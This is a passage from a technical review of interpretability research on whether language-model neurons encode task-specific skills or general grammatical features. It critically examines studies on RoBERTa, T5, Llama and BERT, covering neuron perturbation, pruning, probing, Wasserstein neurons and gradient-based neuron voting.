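Wang and colleagues then computed neuronal importance for every pair of tasks. They found that source tasks of the same type as the evaluation task were again "obviously more important", and concluded that the neurons encode task-specific skills. This result matches the rank correlations but is stronger evidence, because disturbing neurons tests whether the model uses them.

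Ackermann and Ohmer ran a related test with the adversarial data sets described earlier, which keep the task but alter the text to fool models. They zeroed the neurons that ranked highest on the ordinary version of a task and tested the model on the adversarial version, then did the reverse. This harmed T5's performance more than zeroing random neurons did, but it harmed RoBERTa's no more than zeroing random neurons, and sometimes less.

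RoBERTa's neurons seem to be specific both to a task and to ordinary text. The adversarial results are weak evidence for this, because RoBERTa was already right less than half the time on that data, and disturbing neurons that lead to wrong answers can raise accuracy. The T5 result is similarly weak for one of its two tasks, the adversarial Quora questions, where T5 scored 59%, the same as it would by always giving the more common answer. Its 60% on the adversarial version of QNLI, where the labels are balanced, is slightly better evidence that a model can rely on the same neurons when the wording changes.

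### Adapter tuning and BitFit

All of these neurons were top-ranked in a model with a tuned soft prompt, so they might matter only to a model that has one. Wang and colleagues therefore adapted RoBERTa to the tasks in two other ways. Adapter-based tuning inserts small modules into the model and trains only those. BitFit trains only the model's bias terms, the constants each layer adds to its sums. Neither method changes the neurons' weights, the rows of K and V.

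They disturbed neurons in the orders they had earlier obtained with soft prompts. The top neurons were still much more important than random ones, and neuronal importance, averaged over the two methods, was still higher between tasks of the same type. The specificity is therefore not unique to soft prompts.

Wang and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the neurons acquired their skills in pre-training, the original training on text. The frozen weights alone don't prove this, because a neuron's activation also depends on its input, which adapters and soft prompts change, and on its offset, which BitFit can change. A tuning method could in principle give a neuron a new role. But three different methods would be unlikely to give the same roles to the same neurons unless pre-training had already made those neurons suitable. Highly predictive neurons also appear with untuned prompts.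 Together, these findings make pre-training the likely origin of the skills, but they don't show that the untuned model already uses the neurons to judge sentiment or topic.

### Pruning to the top 2%

If a task depends on only a few neurons, the model should be able to perform it without most of the others. Wang and colleagues kept only the top 2% of neurons (about 550 of 27,648) active in the top nine of RoBERTa's twelve layers. They fixed each of the others at its average activation, so that it contributes the same amount whatever the text. These constant contributions can be added to the layer's offset, which makes the neurons' weights unnecessary. The pruned model has two-thirds of the original parameters and runs about 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast on a single processor.

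| Task | Full model (%) | Pruned model (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.8 | 89.3 | −2.5 |
| IMDB | 91.6 | 87.6 | −4.0 |
| Tweet | 70.0 | 69.0 | −1.0 |
| MNLI | 76.8 | 70.0 | −6.8 |
| QNLI | 85.7 | 81.0 | −4.7 |
| AG News | 98.8 | 99.8 | +1.0 |
| DBpedia | 99.7 | 99.0 | −0.7 |

The pruned model does well on sentiment and topic, and noticeably worse on inference. On Tweet, the two best neurons alone scored 14 points below the full model. Using about 550 neurons per task, with the rest of the model intact, recovers nearly all of that difference.

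These results limit how much the tasks can depend on general-feature neurons in the upper layers. If judging sentiment required many upper-layer neurons that track grammar but don't predict the label, fixing those neurons at a constant should have badly hurt performance on SST-2. Performance fell more on MNLI and QNLI, which may rely more on such neurons because inference depends on how the words of two sentences relate. However, pruning left the attention blocks and the bottom three layers untouched, so the model could still get part-of-speech information from them.

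The experiment is weaker evidence that the neurons left after pruning are specific to their task. Wang and colleagues didn't report results for a model that keeps a random 2% of its neurons, or another task's top 2%. If the SST-2 neurons worked nearly as well for MNLI as MNLI's own, the pruning would show that most neurons are dispensable, but not that the useful ones are specialised. The accuracies also come from prompt tuning on the pruned model, so the prompt may have adapted to whichever neurons remained.

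### Predicting which prompts transfer

Noise and pruning both interfere with the model, unlike the measure of shared activation mentioned earlier. That measure comes from *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2021), which also tested soft prompts trained on one task, unchanged, on another. Prompts that worked on other tasks of the same type often did no better than random prompts on tasks of a different type.

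To explain the difference, Su and colleagues fed each prompt to the model without any text to classify. They marked every neuron in the top three layers as active or inactive, then computed the cosine similarity between the lists for each pair of prompts. If two prompts each activate 100 neurons and share 60 of them, their similarity is 0.6. In the large version of RoBERTa, the average similarity was 0.39 for prompts trained for the same task and 0.21 for prompts trained for different tasks. This measure predicted transfer better than any comparison of the prompts' own vectors.

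Wang and colleagues limited their measure to the target task's top 20% of neurons, reasoning that neurons without a role in the task would add noise. This raised the measure's correlation with transfer from 0.53 to 0.71. The result supports task-specificity without relying on how the model reacts to damage, because the neurons that predict a task's labels are also the ones whose activity best indicates whether another task's prompt will work.

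Part of the improvement may come simply from using more neurons in the upper layers, where highly predictive neurons tend to be and where Su and colleagues found activation to be more task-specific. Choosing 20% of neurons from the same layers at random, or by another task's ranking, would show how much of the gain comes from the choice of neurons. The measure also predicted transfer less well in larger versions of T5. Su and colleagues suspect that larger models have more redundant neurons, so two prompts can activate different neurons that do similar jobs.

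### The dispute over selective neurons

Earlier work on image classifiers had cast doubt on the idea that neurons which distinguish between labels are important. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, studied three kinds of network, trained on handwritten digits, small photographs and the large ImageNet collection. They gave each unit a selectivity index:

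selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average over all other classes. The index is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one.

They then set units to zero one at a time and measured the change in the network's loss. In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the harm from removing it was only 0.095. In the photograph network it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers, so removing more selective units tended to do less harm. In the ImageNet network, removing selective units did no more harm than removing others. If this held for RoBERTa, we would learn little about what the model relies on from the neurons that best predict a label.

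Wang and colleagues replied that, apart from the experimental set-up, the main difference was the measure of selectivity. They ranked RoBERTa's neurons by the selectivity index and disturbed them in that order. The neurons ranked highest by the index were no more important than random ones, as Morcos and colleagues had found, while those ranked highest by predictivity were significantly more important on all seven tasks.

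The selectivity index and predictivity can differ widely. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 on 2% of favourable reviews and 0 on all other reviews. Its averages are 0.02 and 0, so its selectivity index is 1, the maximum. But its predictivity is only about 51%, barely better than guessing, because it is inactive on the other 98% of favourable reviews. A neuron with averages of 0.9 and 0.3 has an index of only 0.5, yet it could separate most reviews correctly. The index also assumes that activations are never negative, which is true of the networks Morcos and colleagues studied but not of RoBERTa.

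The reply explains why the index fails in RoBERTa, but it doesn't fully explain the earlier result. Morcos and colleagues repeated their experiments with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activation reveals about the class. Mutual information is closer to predictivity, but it was still generally a poor guide to importance.

Another likely reason is that Morcos and colleagues tested selectivity by removing single units, while Wang and colleagues disturbed many at once. If several units carry the same information, removing any one of them does little harm. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a study that confirmed the finding of Morcos and colleagues for single units but found selectivity mildly beneficial when units were removed cumulatively. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) also warns that redundancy can make single-unit results misleading.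 The two sets of results are therefore compatible, because a group of predictive neurons can be important to RoBERTa even if removing any one of them would have little effect.

### What the normalised scores leave out

When Wang and colleagues compared all pairs of tasks, they converted neuronal importance, measured as an area, to z-scores. For each evaluation task, they subtracted the average area over source tasks and divided by the standard deviation. This makes tasks comparable even when one has much more accuracy to lose than another, but it removes the information about how much harm the neurons of other types do.

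The table shows three invented cases, with importance given as the average extra loss on tweets in percentage points.

| Source task | Case A | Case B | Case C | z-score in all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, first set | 11 | 21 | 16.1 | 1.09 |
| Film reviews, second set | 10 | 20 | 16.0 | 0.90 |
| Inference | 1 | 11 | 15.1 | −0.90 |
| News topics | 0 | 10 | 15.0 | −1.09 |

In case A, the neurons are almost entirely task-specific. In case B, neurons from every task matter, but sentiment neurons matter about twice as much. In case C, nearly all the neurons are general, and the differences between source tasks are trivial. All three cases have the same z-scores. A negative score only means that the source task's neurons matter less than average, so they could still matter far more than random ones.

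The large difference that Wang and colleagues report between the accuracy curves rules out case C, at least for Tweet. Choosing between A and B requires the raw drop in accuracy from disturbing neurons of other types. The accuracy curves for each task show this drop, but Wang and colleagues don't summarise it in numbers, and they base their general conclusion on the z-scores. The evidence is therefore good that neurons matter more for tasks of their own type, but less clear about how little they matter for other tasks.

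### One amount of noise for every neuron

Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 affects some neurons much more than others. Suppose one neuron's activation is always 0.6 higher for favourable reviews than for unfavourable ones (again an invented figure). A cut-off halfway between the two values would be wrong only when the noise exceeds 0.3, which happens about once in 700 times, so the neuron remains almost perfectly informative. If another neuron's values are only 0.06 apart, the same noise pushes it over its cut-off 38% of the time, which makes it nearly useless.

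Noise can also hurt performance without destroying any information. A neuron whose activation is usually near zero adds almost nothing to the layer's output, but with noise it adds random multiples of its row of V, which can produce the kind of unusual state mentioned earlier.

Other researchers accounted for the scale of activations. Morcos and colleagues set the size of the noise for each unit according to how much its activation normally varies. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, used noise with a standard deviation of 2 for T5, twenty times the value for RoBERTa, because T5's activations are larger. Ackermann and Ohmer set activations to zero instead of adding noise, to avoid the problem of differing scales.

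This problem makes the size of any one importance hard to interpret, but it probably doesn't explain the difference between types. If the top topic neurons were unusually sensitive to noise, the topic order would do extra harm on every evaluation task, including sentiment and inference. That sensitivity would not make each order most harmful to tasks of its own type. Predictive neurons are also concentrated in the upper layers, while random ones come from all layers. A random order matched by layer would be a fairer baseline, but the mismatch affects all source tasks similarly, so it probably doesn't explain the difference between types either.

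### The missing part-of-speech order

Because none of the seven tasks requires identifying parts of speech, none of the orders put part-of-speech neurons first. The experiment therefore never measured the effect of disturbing those neurons.

The design would also tend to hide the importance of general neurons. The adjective neuron described earlier would rank near the bottom for sentiment. If it doesn't predict the other tasks' labels either, every task's order would place it late, while a random order would place it halfway through on average. Any harm from disturbing it would therefore lower the random curve first and make the source tasks' own neurons look slightly less important. The results would not show that it matters to all seven tasks.

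Results from T5 confirm that ranking neurons by predictivity can miss some that the model needs. Zhang and colleagues divided the neurons in each layer into groups that tend to be active together. When they disturbed more than about 6% of neurons, disturbing the groups with the highest total predictivity over four tasks did more damage than disturbing the same share of individually top-ranked neurons. Some neurons with lower individual scores must therefore have contributed, and the researchers conclude that neurons in a group work together.

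They also disturbed individual neurons in order of their summed predictivity over the four tasks, which lowered average accuracy more than any single task's order did. Some neurons may serve several types of task, but this result doesn't establish that, because the combined order also includes neurons specialized for each task. Disturbing those would lower average accuracy even if the tasks shared no neurons.

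One of the four tasks, CoLA, is to judge whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable, so its order is closer to a grammatical one than anything in the RoBERTa study. However, Zhang and colleagues reported only averages over tasks, and they list syntax among the functions they did not study. Judging whether a whole sentence is acceptable also differs from recognising its nouns and verbs.

The missing test is to rank RoBERTa's neurons by how well they distinguish grammatical classes, disturb them in that order, and measure accuracy on all seven tasks. If accuracy fell on every task by much more than when random neurons are disturbed, RoBERTa would depend on general grammatical neurons as well as task-specific ones. If it fell no more than with random neurons, that would be strong evidence against the view that neurons encode general features such as part-of-speech, at least for individual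 neurons and these tasks.

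## Neurons selected for part-of-speech and grammar

Unlike Wang and colleagues, some researchers have started with grammatical features and looked for the units that encode them. Early studies ranked the dimensions of a model's word vectors, and more recent ones examine the feed-forward neurons of models with billions of parameters.

### Ranking dimensions with a linear probe

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal values to test what information they contain. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues probed recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one word at a time. Some of the networks translated sentences and others predicted the next word. The researchers ran each network on 20,000 sentences, recorded the vector for every word, and trained a logistic regression to predict the word's grammatical class, or tag, from that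 vector.

The probe has one weight θ for every pairing of a dimension with a tag. Training minimises

−Σ log P(tag | word) + λ₁ Σ|θ| + λ₂ Σθ²

The first term rewards correct predictions. The second pushes weights to exactly zero, so the probe relies on few dimensions. The third spreads weight over dimensions that carry the same information. With the second term alone, the probe would keep one of those dimensions more or less arbitrarily, as happened with the hallucination neurons in Gemma. Statisticians call the combination an elastic net.

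The algorithm then uses the weights to rank the dimensions. For each tag, it takes the fewest dimensions whose absolute weights add up to a small share of that tag's total. It raises the share step by step and lists the dimensions in the order they first appear. With the invented weights below, a share of 50% selects A for nouns and D for verbs, so they rank first. Raising the share to 80% adds B for nouns, and C comes last.

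| Dimension | Weight for noun | Weight for verb |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| D | 0.0 | 0.8 |

This ranking can identify neurons that Wang and colleagues' score would miss. For example, the adjective neuron described earlier would get a large weight for the adjective tag.

### How few dimensions are enough

In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) applied the method to BERT-base and three other models. BERT-base has 9,984 dimensions, counting 768 at each of 13 levels (the input vectors and the outputs of 12 layers). They retrained the probe on only the top-ranked dimensions, adding 1% at a time until its accuracy was within about half a point of the full probe's.

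| What the probe predicts for each word in BERT | All dimensions (%) | Dimensions kept | Accuracy with those (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech | 96.0 | 400 (4%) | 95.9 |
| Semantic class, such as place or event | 92.1 | 400 (4%) | 92.1 |
| Phrase type, such as noun phrase | 95.0 | 1,000 (10%) | 95.0 |
| Detailed syntactic role | 92.2 | 1,500 (15%) | 92.4 |

The part-of-speech probe still reached 93.7% with only 250 dimensions. XLNet, a model of the same size with a different training method, needed the same number of dimensions as BERT on each of the four tasks.

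Part-of-speech is easy to predict, though, because most words nearly always belong to one class. In the English data that Dalvi and colleagues used, giving every word its most common tag was right 91.6% of the time. The probe scored 93.5% with the translation network's whole vector and 91.2% with the best fifth of its dimensions, so those dimensions did no better than the most common tag. A probe can evidently succeed by recognising the word, without any information about how it is used in the sentence.

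Durrani and colleagues tested whether the probe was memorising words by using a control task in which each word has a fixed random tag, so the probe can only succeed by memorisation. Accuracy on the real task was 14 points higher than on the control with all of BERT's dimensions, and 32 points higher with the best 400. These gaps imply that the probe got about 82% of the random tags right with all dimensions and about 64% with 400. The selected dimensions therefore carry less word-specific information, but still enough for the probe to memorise many of the random tags.

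The number of dimensions also varied with the word class. Dalvi and colleagues counted the dimensions in their translation networks that together held a quarter of the weight for a tag. Nouns, verbs and adjectives, classes that constantly gain new members, had several dozen each. Question adverbs such as "when" had fewer than ten, and month names had about two. All forms of adjective shared some dimensions, while comparatives and superlatives also had their own.

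Some individual dimensions were easy to interpret. One had high positive values on present-tense verbs such as "supports" and strongly negative values on past-tense verbs such as "misappropriated". Another responded to months, although "presidential" was also among its top ten words. These look like general features because they respond to a kind of word, whatever the text is about.

### The quality of the probe and the quality of the ranking

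Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, raised two objections to this approach. First, researchers who use the same probe to rank neurons and to evaluate the ranking confound the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe. Second, a model does not necessarily use the information it encodes.

The translation results illustrate the confounding. Dalvi and colleagues first tested their ranking by keeping some dimensions, setting the rest to zero, and running the probe they had already trained. It scored 69.8% on English part-of-speech with the top 10% of dimensions and 15.8% with the bottom 10%, a gap of 54 points. When they trained a new probe on each set, the scores were 89.1% and 80.6%, a gap of 8.5 points. Most of the original gap therefore reflected which dimensions the first probe had learned to rely on rather than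 which ones held the information.

The same problem affects comparisons between ranking methods. If method A beats method B when each uses its own probe, A may have the better ranking or merely the better probe. Separating the two explanations requires testing both rankings with both probes.

Dalvi and colleagues partly tested whether the translation network uses these dimensions by removing them. They compared the part-of-speech ranking with one that didn't involve grammar. For the second ranking, they trained several networks for the same job and ranked each dimension by its highest correlation with any dimension of another network, reasoning that separately trained networks will all learn whatever the job requires. Removing the top 50 of about 2,000 dimensions in the second ranking lowered the network's score by 15 to 20 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely a translation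 matches a human one. Removing the bottom 50 lowered it by half a point.

Removing dimensions in part-of-speech order did less damage than removing them in the top-first order, but more than in the bottom-first order. The comparison did not include a random order, so it doesn't show whether the part-of-speech dimensions matter more than average. Even a clear result would apply only to dimensions, not to feed-forward neurons.

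### Neurons that affect the class of the next word in Llama 3

In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025) looked for grammatical neurons based on their effect on the model's output. They studied Llama-3-8B, a text-generating model from Meta with 32 layers of 14,336 feed-forward neurons each, or 458,752 in total.

The researchers needed sentence openings that determine the class of the next word, as "They decided to" more or less requires a verb. They took openings from sentences in the British National Corpus and had another language model complete each one in ten ways. They kept an opening only if the real next word and all ten alternatives belonged to the same class. The final set had 2,000 openings for nouns, 2,000 for verbs, 500 for adjectives and 300 for adverbs, and they used half of it to find neurons.

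For each opening, they gave every neuron an attribution score, an estimate of how much the neuron contributes to the prediction:

score = (v/10) × Σₖ gradient of P when the neuron's value is kv/10, for k = 1 to 10

Here v is the neuron's actual value and P is the probability that the next word belongs to the class. The method moves the neuron's value from zero to v in ten steps and measures how fast P changes at each step. The result approximates how much P differs when the neuron's value is v instead of zero. Like the Qwen neurons described earlier, each Llama neuron multiplies two weighted sums, one of which first goes through a non-linear function. The researchers scored the other sum.

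They narrowed the neurons down in three steps:

1. For each opening, they kept the top 5% of neurons in every layer, about 700.
2. For each word class, they took the 100 neurons in each layer that made the top 5% most often.
3. They applied a chi-squared test, which compares how often a neuron made the top 5% for each class with what the mix of classes in the data would predict. They dropped the neurons whose pattern could easily be chance.

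This left 5,228 neurons, or 1.1% of the total. The researchers disabled all of them, tested 200 openings for each class, and counted how often the class of the predicted word changed. For comparison, they disabled the same number of randomly chosen neurons in each layer.

| Class of the original prediction | Class changed, selected neurons (%) | Class changed, random neurons (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective | 59.2 | 4.1 |
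| Verb | 46.3 | 4.5 |
| Adverb | 37.0 | 0.85 |
| Noun | 22.3 | 4.9 |
| Average | 41.2 | 3.6 |

Saki Norouzi and colleagues conclude that some neurons specialise in grammar. Ablating the selected neurons does have a much larger effect than ablating random ones. Because this evidence comes from ablation, it avoids the objection that a model may not use the information a probe finds.

But the ablation doesn't rule out general damage. The neurons with the highest attribution scores are the ones that contribute most to predictions, and disabling 5,228 of them could make the model worse at everything. The class of the next word would then change along with the word itself. Random neurons are a weak control because most contribute little to any given prediction. The researchers do not report how well the altered model predicts ordinary text, whether its new words still fit the sentence, or how it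 performs on other tasks.

The selection figures suggest that many of the neurons are not tied to one class. Four lists of 100 neurons in each of 32 layers give 12,800 entries, but the researchers' counts of different neurons in each layer add up to only 6,623. The average selected neuron therefore appears on nearly two lists, whereas lists drawn at random would hardly overlap.

The chi-squared test was meant to remove neurons that contribute regardless of class, but it kept 79% of them. With about 2,400 openings, it detects quite small differences. Suppose a neuron made the top 5% for 60% of the noun openings, 50% of the verb openings and 55% of the rest (invented figures). It would pass the test at the 5% level the researchers used, even though it contributes almost equally to predicting every class.

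The 1,395 neurons that failed the test would have been a better control, because they had also scored high repeatedly but showed no detectable preference for any class. If disabling an equal number of the selected neurons changed the word class far more often than disabling these, the damage would be grammatical. The researchers also disabled all four classes' neurons together, so the table can't show whether any of them are specific to one class. Disabling only the neurons that favour verbs, then testing verbs and nouns separately, would help determine this.

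The differences between word classes are as consistent with general damage to the model as with a grammatical explanation. Nouns changed least and adjectives most. A damaged model might fall back on nouns, which are common and can often appear where an adjective would ("a house" instead of "a very old house"). Checking this would require knowing which classes replaced the original ones, but the reported figures give only the number of changes.

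Saki Norouzi and colleagues drew a second kind of evidence from the half of the openings they had held back. They trained a classifier to predict the class of the next word from which of the selected neurons were in the top 5%. Its accuracy averaged 84% across layers, compared with about 42% for always answering "noun". However, the classifier's inputs are based on attribution scores rather than raw activations. In their formula, an attribution score measures the effect on the probability of a particular class, so calculating the scores already involves the answer the classifier has to give. This may partly explain its accuracy.

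Recognising a word's class is also different from choosing the class of the next word. A neuron that marks adjectives in a review could help later layers find the words that express an opinion, but a neuron that makes the model more likely to write an adjective next would not. The Llama neurons are of the second type by design, so even a perfectly controlled version of this experiment would not fully answer the original question.

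### Wasserstein neurons

*Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) controlled for general damage much more carefully. It did not use grammar to choose neurons, so the selection could not bias the results toward a grammatical effect.

Kong and colleagues chose neurons by the distribution of their pre-activations. A pre-activation is the weighted sum a neuron computes before applying the non-linear function f. Over a long text, most neurons' pre-activations form something close to a bell curve, but a few neurons have lopsided distributions or several separate peaks. They rescaled each neuron's values to mean 0 and variance 1 and measured their Wasserstein distance from a bell curve, which is roughly the average distance the values would have to move to form one. A neuron with a perfect bell curve scores 0, while one whose rescaled values are −1 half the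 time and 1 the other half would score about 0.54 on the simplest version of the measure. The highest scorers, usually the top 1% in each layer, are called "Wasserstein neurons".

These neurons also tend to give very different outputs for similar inputs. In Pythia 1.4B, a small research model, one of them separates "for" from "the" even when the two tokens' vectors are close together. Others in the same layer separate "and" from other words, past-tense verbs from other words, or punctuation from words. Kong and colleagues picked these as clear examples, so we can't infer from them how common such neurons are. But they are the closest feed-forward counterpart to the grammatical features that earlier studies found in dimensions.

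Much of this separation is between tokens that both have negative values. ReLU would turn all negative pre-activations into zero, but most current models use smoother functions such as SiLU, which is x/(1 + e⁻ˣ). SiLU turns −1 into −0.27 and −5 into −0.03, so two negative pre-activations can still give different activations. In eight of the ten pairs of tokens that the Pythia neuron separated most, both tokens had negative values.

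Kong and colleagues therefore set the negative pre-activations of the Wasserstein neurons to zero ("clamping") and left the positive ones unchanged. In Llama 3.1 8B, 1% of each layer is about 4,600 neurons in total, close to the number that Saki Norouzi and colleagues disabled in a closely related model. Neither group compared its set of neurons with the other's.

### Grammar tests and other tests

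BLiMP and TSE are collections of sentence pairs that test a language model's grammar. In each pair, one sentence is grammatical and the other is not, such as "The keys to the cabinet are here" and "The keys to the cabinet is here" (an invented pair). A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. BLiMP has 67,000 pairs covering 13 broad areas of grammar. TSE has about 350,000 pairs covering subject-verb agreement, reflexives such as "herself", and words such as "ever" that need a negative or similar context.

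The researchers also ran eight multiple-choice tests of science, common sense, reading and truthfulness, with two controls. One clamped the same number of random neurons. The other clamped enough of the neurons with the most bell-shaped distributions to raise the model's perplexity on ordinary text by the same amount. Perplexity rises as a model gives lower probability to the words that actually come next. Matching the increase took 40% of all neurons in Llama, 50% in Mistral 7B and 20% in Qwen3 8B.

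| Model | Test | Unaltered (%) | Change, Wasserstein neurons (points) | Change, perplexity-matched control (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | TSE | 84.4 | −29.2 | +1.5 |
| | BLiMP | 81.2 | −3.7 | +0.3 |
| | Average of eight other tests | 74 | −4 | −11 |
| Mistral 7B | TSE | 84.6 | −30.0 | +2.6 |
| | BLiMP | 83.3 | −5.4 | −0.5 |
| | Average of eight other tests | 73 | −1 | −8 |
| Qwen3 8B | TSE | 84.8 | −6.2 | −2.4 |
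| | BLiMP | 82.5 | −1.9 | −1.2 |
| | Average of eight other tests | 75 | −2 | −2 |

Clamping random neurons changed almost nothing. Kong and colleagues describe the Llama result as a double dissociation, meaning that each intervention harms a different ability more than the other intervention does. This is much stronger evidence than a comparison with random neurons, because the two altered models predict ordinary text about equally badly, yet one has lost most of its ability on TSE and the other has lost none.

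The result for BLiMP is less clear. In Llama, BLiMP fell 3.7 points, about the same as the average loss on the eight tests that don't measure grammar, and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell 7.2 points. BLiMP differs from the other tests because the control lowered their scores a lot but left BLiMP's intact. The very large effect appeared only on TSE, which covers a few kinds of grammatical dependency. Mistral gives the best evidence for neurons specific to grammar, since its scores on the eight other tests barely changed.

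The pattern mostly disappears in Qwen. Clamping the Wasserstein neurons did more harm than the control on grammar, but also slightly more on the other tests. Kong and colleagues acknowledge the variation and say that the grammar losses in Qwen were still larger than the losses on the other tests. This is doubtful for BLiMP, because its loss is about equal to the average loss on the other eight tests.

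The researchers also found that determiners such as "the", punctuation, auxiliary verbs and particles became harder for Llama to predict than in the control, but nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs did not. Saki Norouzi and colleagues studied these last four classes, so the two Llama experiments seem to concern different parts of grammar.

Kong and colleagues clamped the same set of neurons at successive stages of Pythia 1.4B's training. Clamping damaged grammar more as the neurons' distributions moved away from a bell curve, and neither control showed a similar trend. This makes it less likely that the grammatical effect is a coincidence in the fully trained models.

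The experiments show less about what these neurons do across their full range of values. Setting their positive values to zero raised perplexity even more than clamping the negative ones, but the researchers report only perplexity for that version. A Wasserstein neuron might therefore affect grammar through its negative values and something else through its positive values.

### Whether a grammar neuron is a general one

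These results don't clearly support either answer. A neuron that distinguishes determiners from prepositions encodes a general linguistic feature in this report's sense, because every text has grammar. But if many tasks relied on that feature, clamping these neurons should have hurt many tasks, and in Mistral it hardly did.

One possible reason is that the other tests don't need much grammar. A model can often answer a school science question from its content words, and it can usually understand a sentence with an agreement error, such as "the keys to the cabinet is here". Agreement matters a great deal for writing correct English but little for choosing among four answers. So a feature can be general, in that it occurs everywhere, and still matter mainly to one type of task.

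Measured per neuron, however, the effect of clamping suggests that Wasserstein neurons are general as well as grammatical. In Llama, clamping a random 1% of neurons did not lower the average score on the eight other tests, while clamping the Wasserstein 1% lowered it by 4 points. The perplexity-matched control involved 40 times as many neurons but did less than three times as much harm. So a typical Wasserstein neuron matters far more to the other tests than a typical neuron with a bell-shaped distribution.

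Both descriptions are correct, because they use different baselines. The matched control tests whether the damage is greater for grammar, which it is in Llama and Mistral. The random control tests whether the neurons matter outside grammar, and in Llama they do. The random control is more relevant to the question about RoBERTa's neurons, because Wang and colleagues also compared their task neurons with random ones. On that basis, Llama has a small group of neurons that encode grammatical distinctions and also contribute to reading, common sense and science questions.

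However, none of the eight tests covers sentiment or topic, and only some resemble inference. Classifying film reviews may hardly depend on these neurons. The pruned version of RoBERTa is some evidence for this, since it classified sentiment well with all but 2% of its upper-layer neurons fixed, although its lower layers were intact.

### One probe for 22 tasks

Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, built a benchmark that includes both part-of-speech tagging and sentiment, so researchers can rank neurons for each with the same method. It has 22 multiple-choice tasks, nearly all with 8,000 questions. Four are linguistic: identifying a word's part of speech, identifying a phrase's type, classifying names (as a person or a place, for instance) and choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair. Others cover sentiment, topic, inference, factual knowledge, toxicity and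 several languages.

To score a neuron, the researchers shifted its activation up and down in small steps and recorded the probability of the correct answer each time. Within a modest range, the points lay close to a straight line for over 90% of neurons in most of the seven models they tested (Qwen2.5-7B, at 65%, was the exception). The neuron's score, called the "neuron empirical gradient", is the slope of this line. A slope of 0.01 would mean that raising the activation by 1 raises the probability of the answer by one percentage point.

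Measuring slopes this way takes 100 runs of the model per neuron and question, so the researchers estimate them from gradients, which a single backward pass provides for all neurons. They multiply each gradient by the sign of the neuron's activation. This step is odd, because a gradient is already the slope for small changes. It would make sense if the shifts changed the activation's magnitude rather than its signed value. In Llama 2 7B, the estimates had a correlation of 0.81 with the measured slopes.

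The simplest version of the probe takes a vote among neurons. For each question, it calculates every neuron's slope for each possible answer. It then ranks neurons by how consistently their slope is highest, or how consistently it is lowest, for the correct answer on the training questions. On a new question, each top-ranked neuron votes for the answer with its highest or lowest slope, whichever marked the correct answer in training, and the answer with the most votes wins. The researchers tried 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 8,192 voting neurons, and kept the number that did best on separate questions.

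The table shows part of the results for Llama 2 7B, which has 352,256 feed-forward neurons. The prompts included one worked example for each possible answer.

| Task | Guessing (%) | The model's own answer (%) | Vote of the top neurons (%) | Neurons voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech | 25.0 | 57.3 | 62.1 | 16 |
| Phrase type | 25.0 | 27.1 | 39.1 | 64 |
| Names | 25.0 | 36.1 | 49.7 | 64 |
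| Grammatical sentence | 50.0 | 50.6 | 83.3 | 64 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 50.0 | 97.0 | 96.9 | 64 |
| News topics (AG News) | 25.0 | 58.8 | 68.9 | 512 |
| Inference (MNLI) | 33.3 | 51.0 | 58.6 | 64 |
| Paraphrase (PAWS) | 50.0 | 52.4 | 82.1 | 32 |
| Common sense | 20.0 | 61.0 | 63.4 | 8,192 |

When asked which of two sentences is grammatically acceptable, the model does no better than guessing, but a vote among 64 of its neurons is right five times out of six. Like RoBERTa on adversarial text, the model contains information about the answer that it doesn't use when responding.

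For part-of-speech, 16 of 352,256 neurons beat the model's own answer, but the model does badly at this task, and 62% is far below the 96% that a probe gets from BERT's dimensions. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Llama has to understand a question about a quoted word and then choose a letter. The neurons that predict this letter may be more involved in answering questions about grammar than in handling grammar during ordinary reading.

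A second probe combined neurons in a random forest, a collection of decision trees, and scored exactly 100% on many tasks, including predicting how many stars a customer gave a product on Amazon. That score is hard to believe, because people who write similar reviews give different numbers of stars. The set-up may have leaked the answers to the forest. The voting results look more credible, though a leak could have affected them too.

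Wang and colleagues' original activation score also works on models of this size. Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga applied it to six of the tasks, not including part-of-speech, in four models, using fewer training questions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score reached 88.3% on news topics, compared with 81.2% for the slope-based vote and 77.0% for the model's own answer. The slope-based vote did a little better on names and common sense.

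### How many neurons a task needs

The numbers in the last column of the table are too unstable to support conclusions about how many neurons each skill uses, such as a few dozen for grammar and thousands for common sense. Without worked examples in the prompt, the best number fell from 16 to 4 for part-of-speech and rose from 64 to 1,024 for film reviews, although accuracy on film reviews barely changed.

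The neurons are also largely interchangeable. Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga split the ranked neurons into blocks of 64 and tested each block's vote separately. Accuracy fell only gradually down the ranking, and even the lowest blocks did better than guessing. The earlier caution about redundant neurons therefore applies both to these neurons and to the 400 dimensions in BERT.

Part of the reason may be that a slope depends on the whole model, not only on the neuron. Changing a neuron tends to move the probability of a likely answer more than that of an answer with a probability near zero. A neuron's slopes can therefore show which answer the model already gives a higher probability, even if the neuron encodes nothing about the task. This would explain why so many neurons can vote successfully, and why the vote on film reviews comes so close to the model's own score.

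### Comparing the neurons of different tasks

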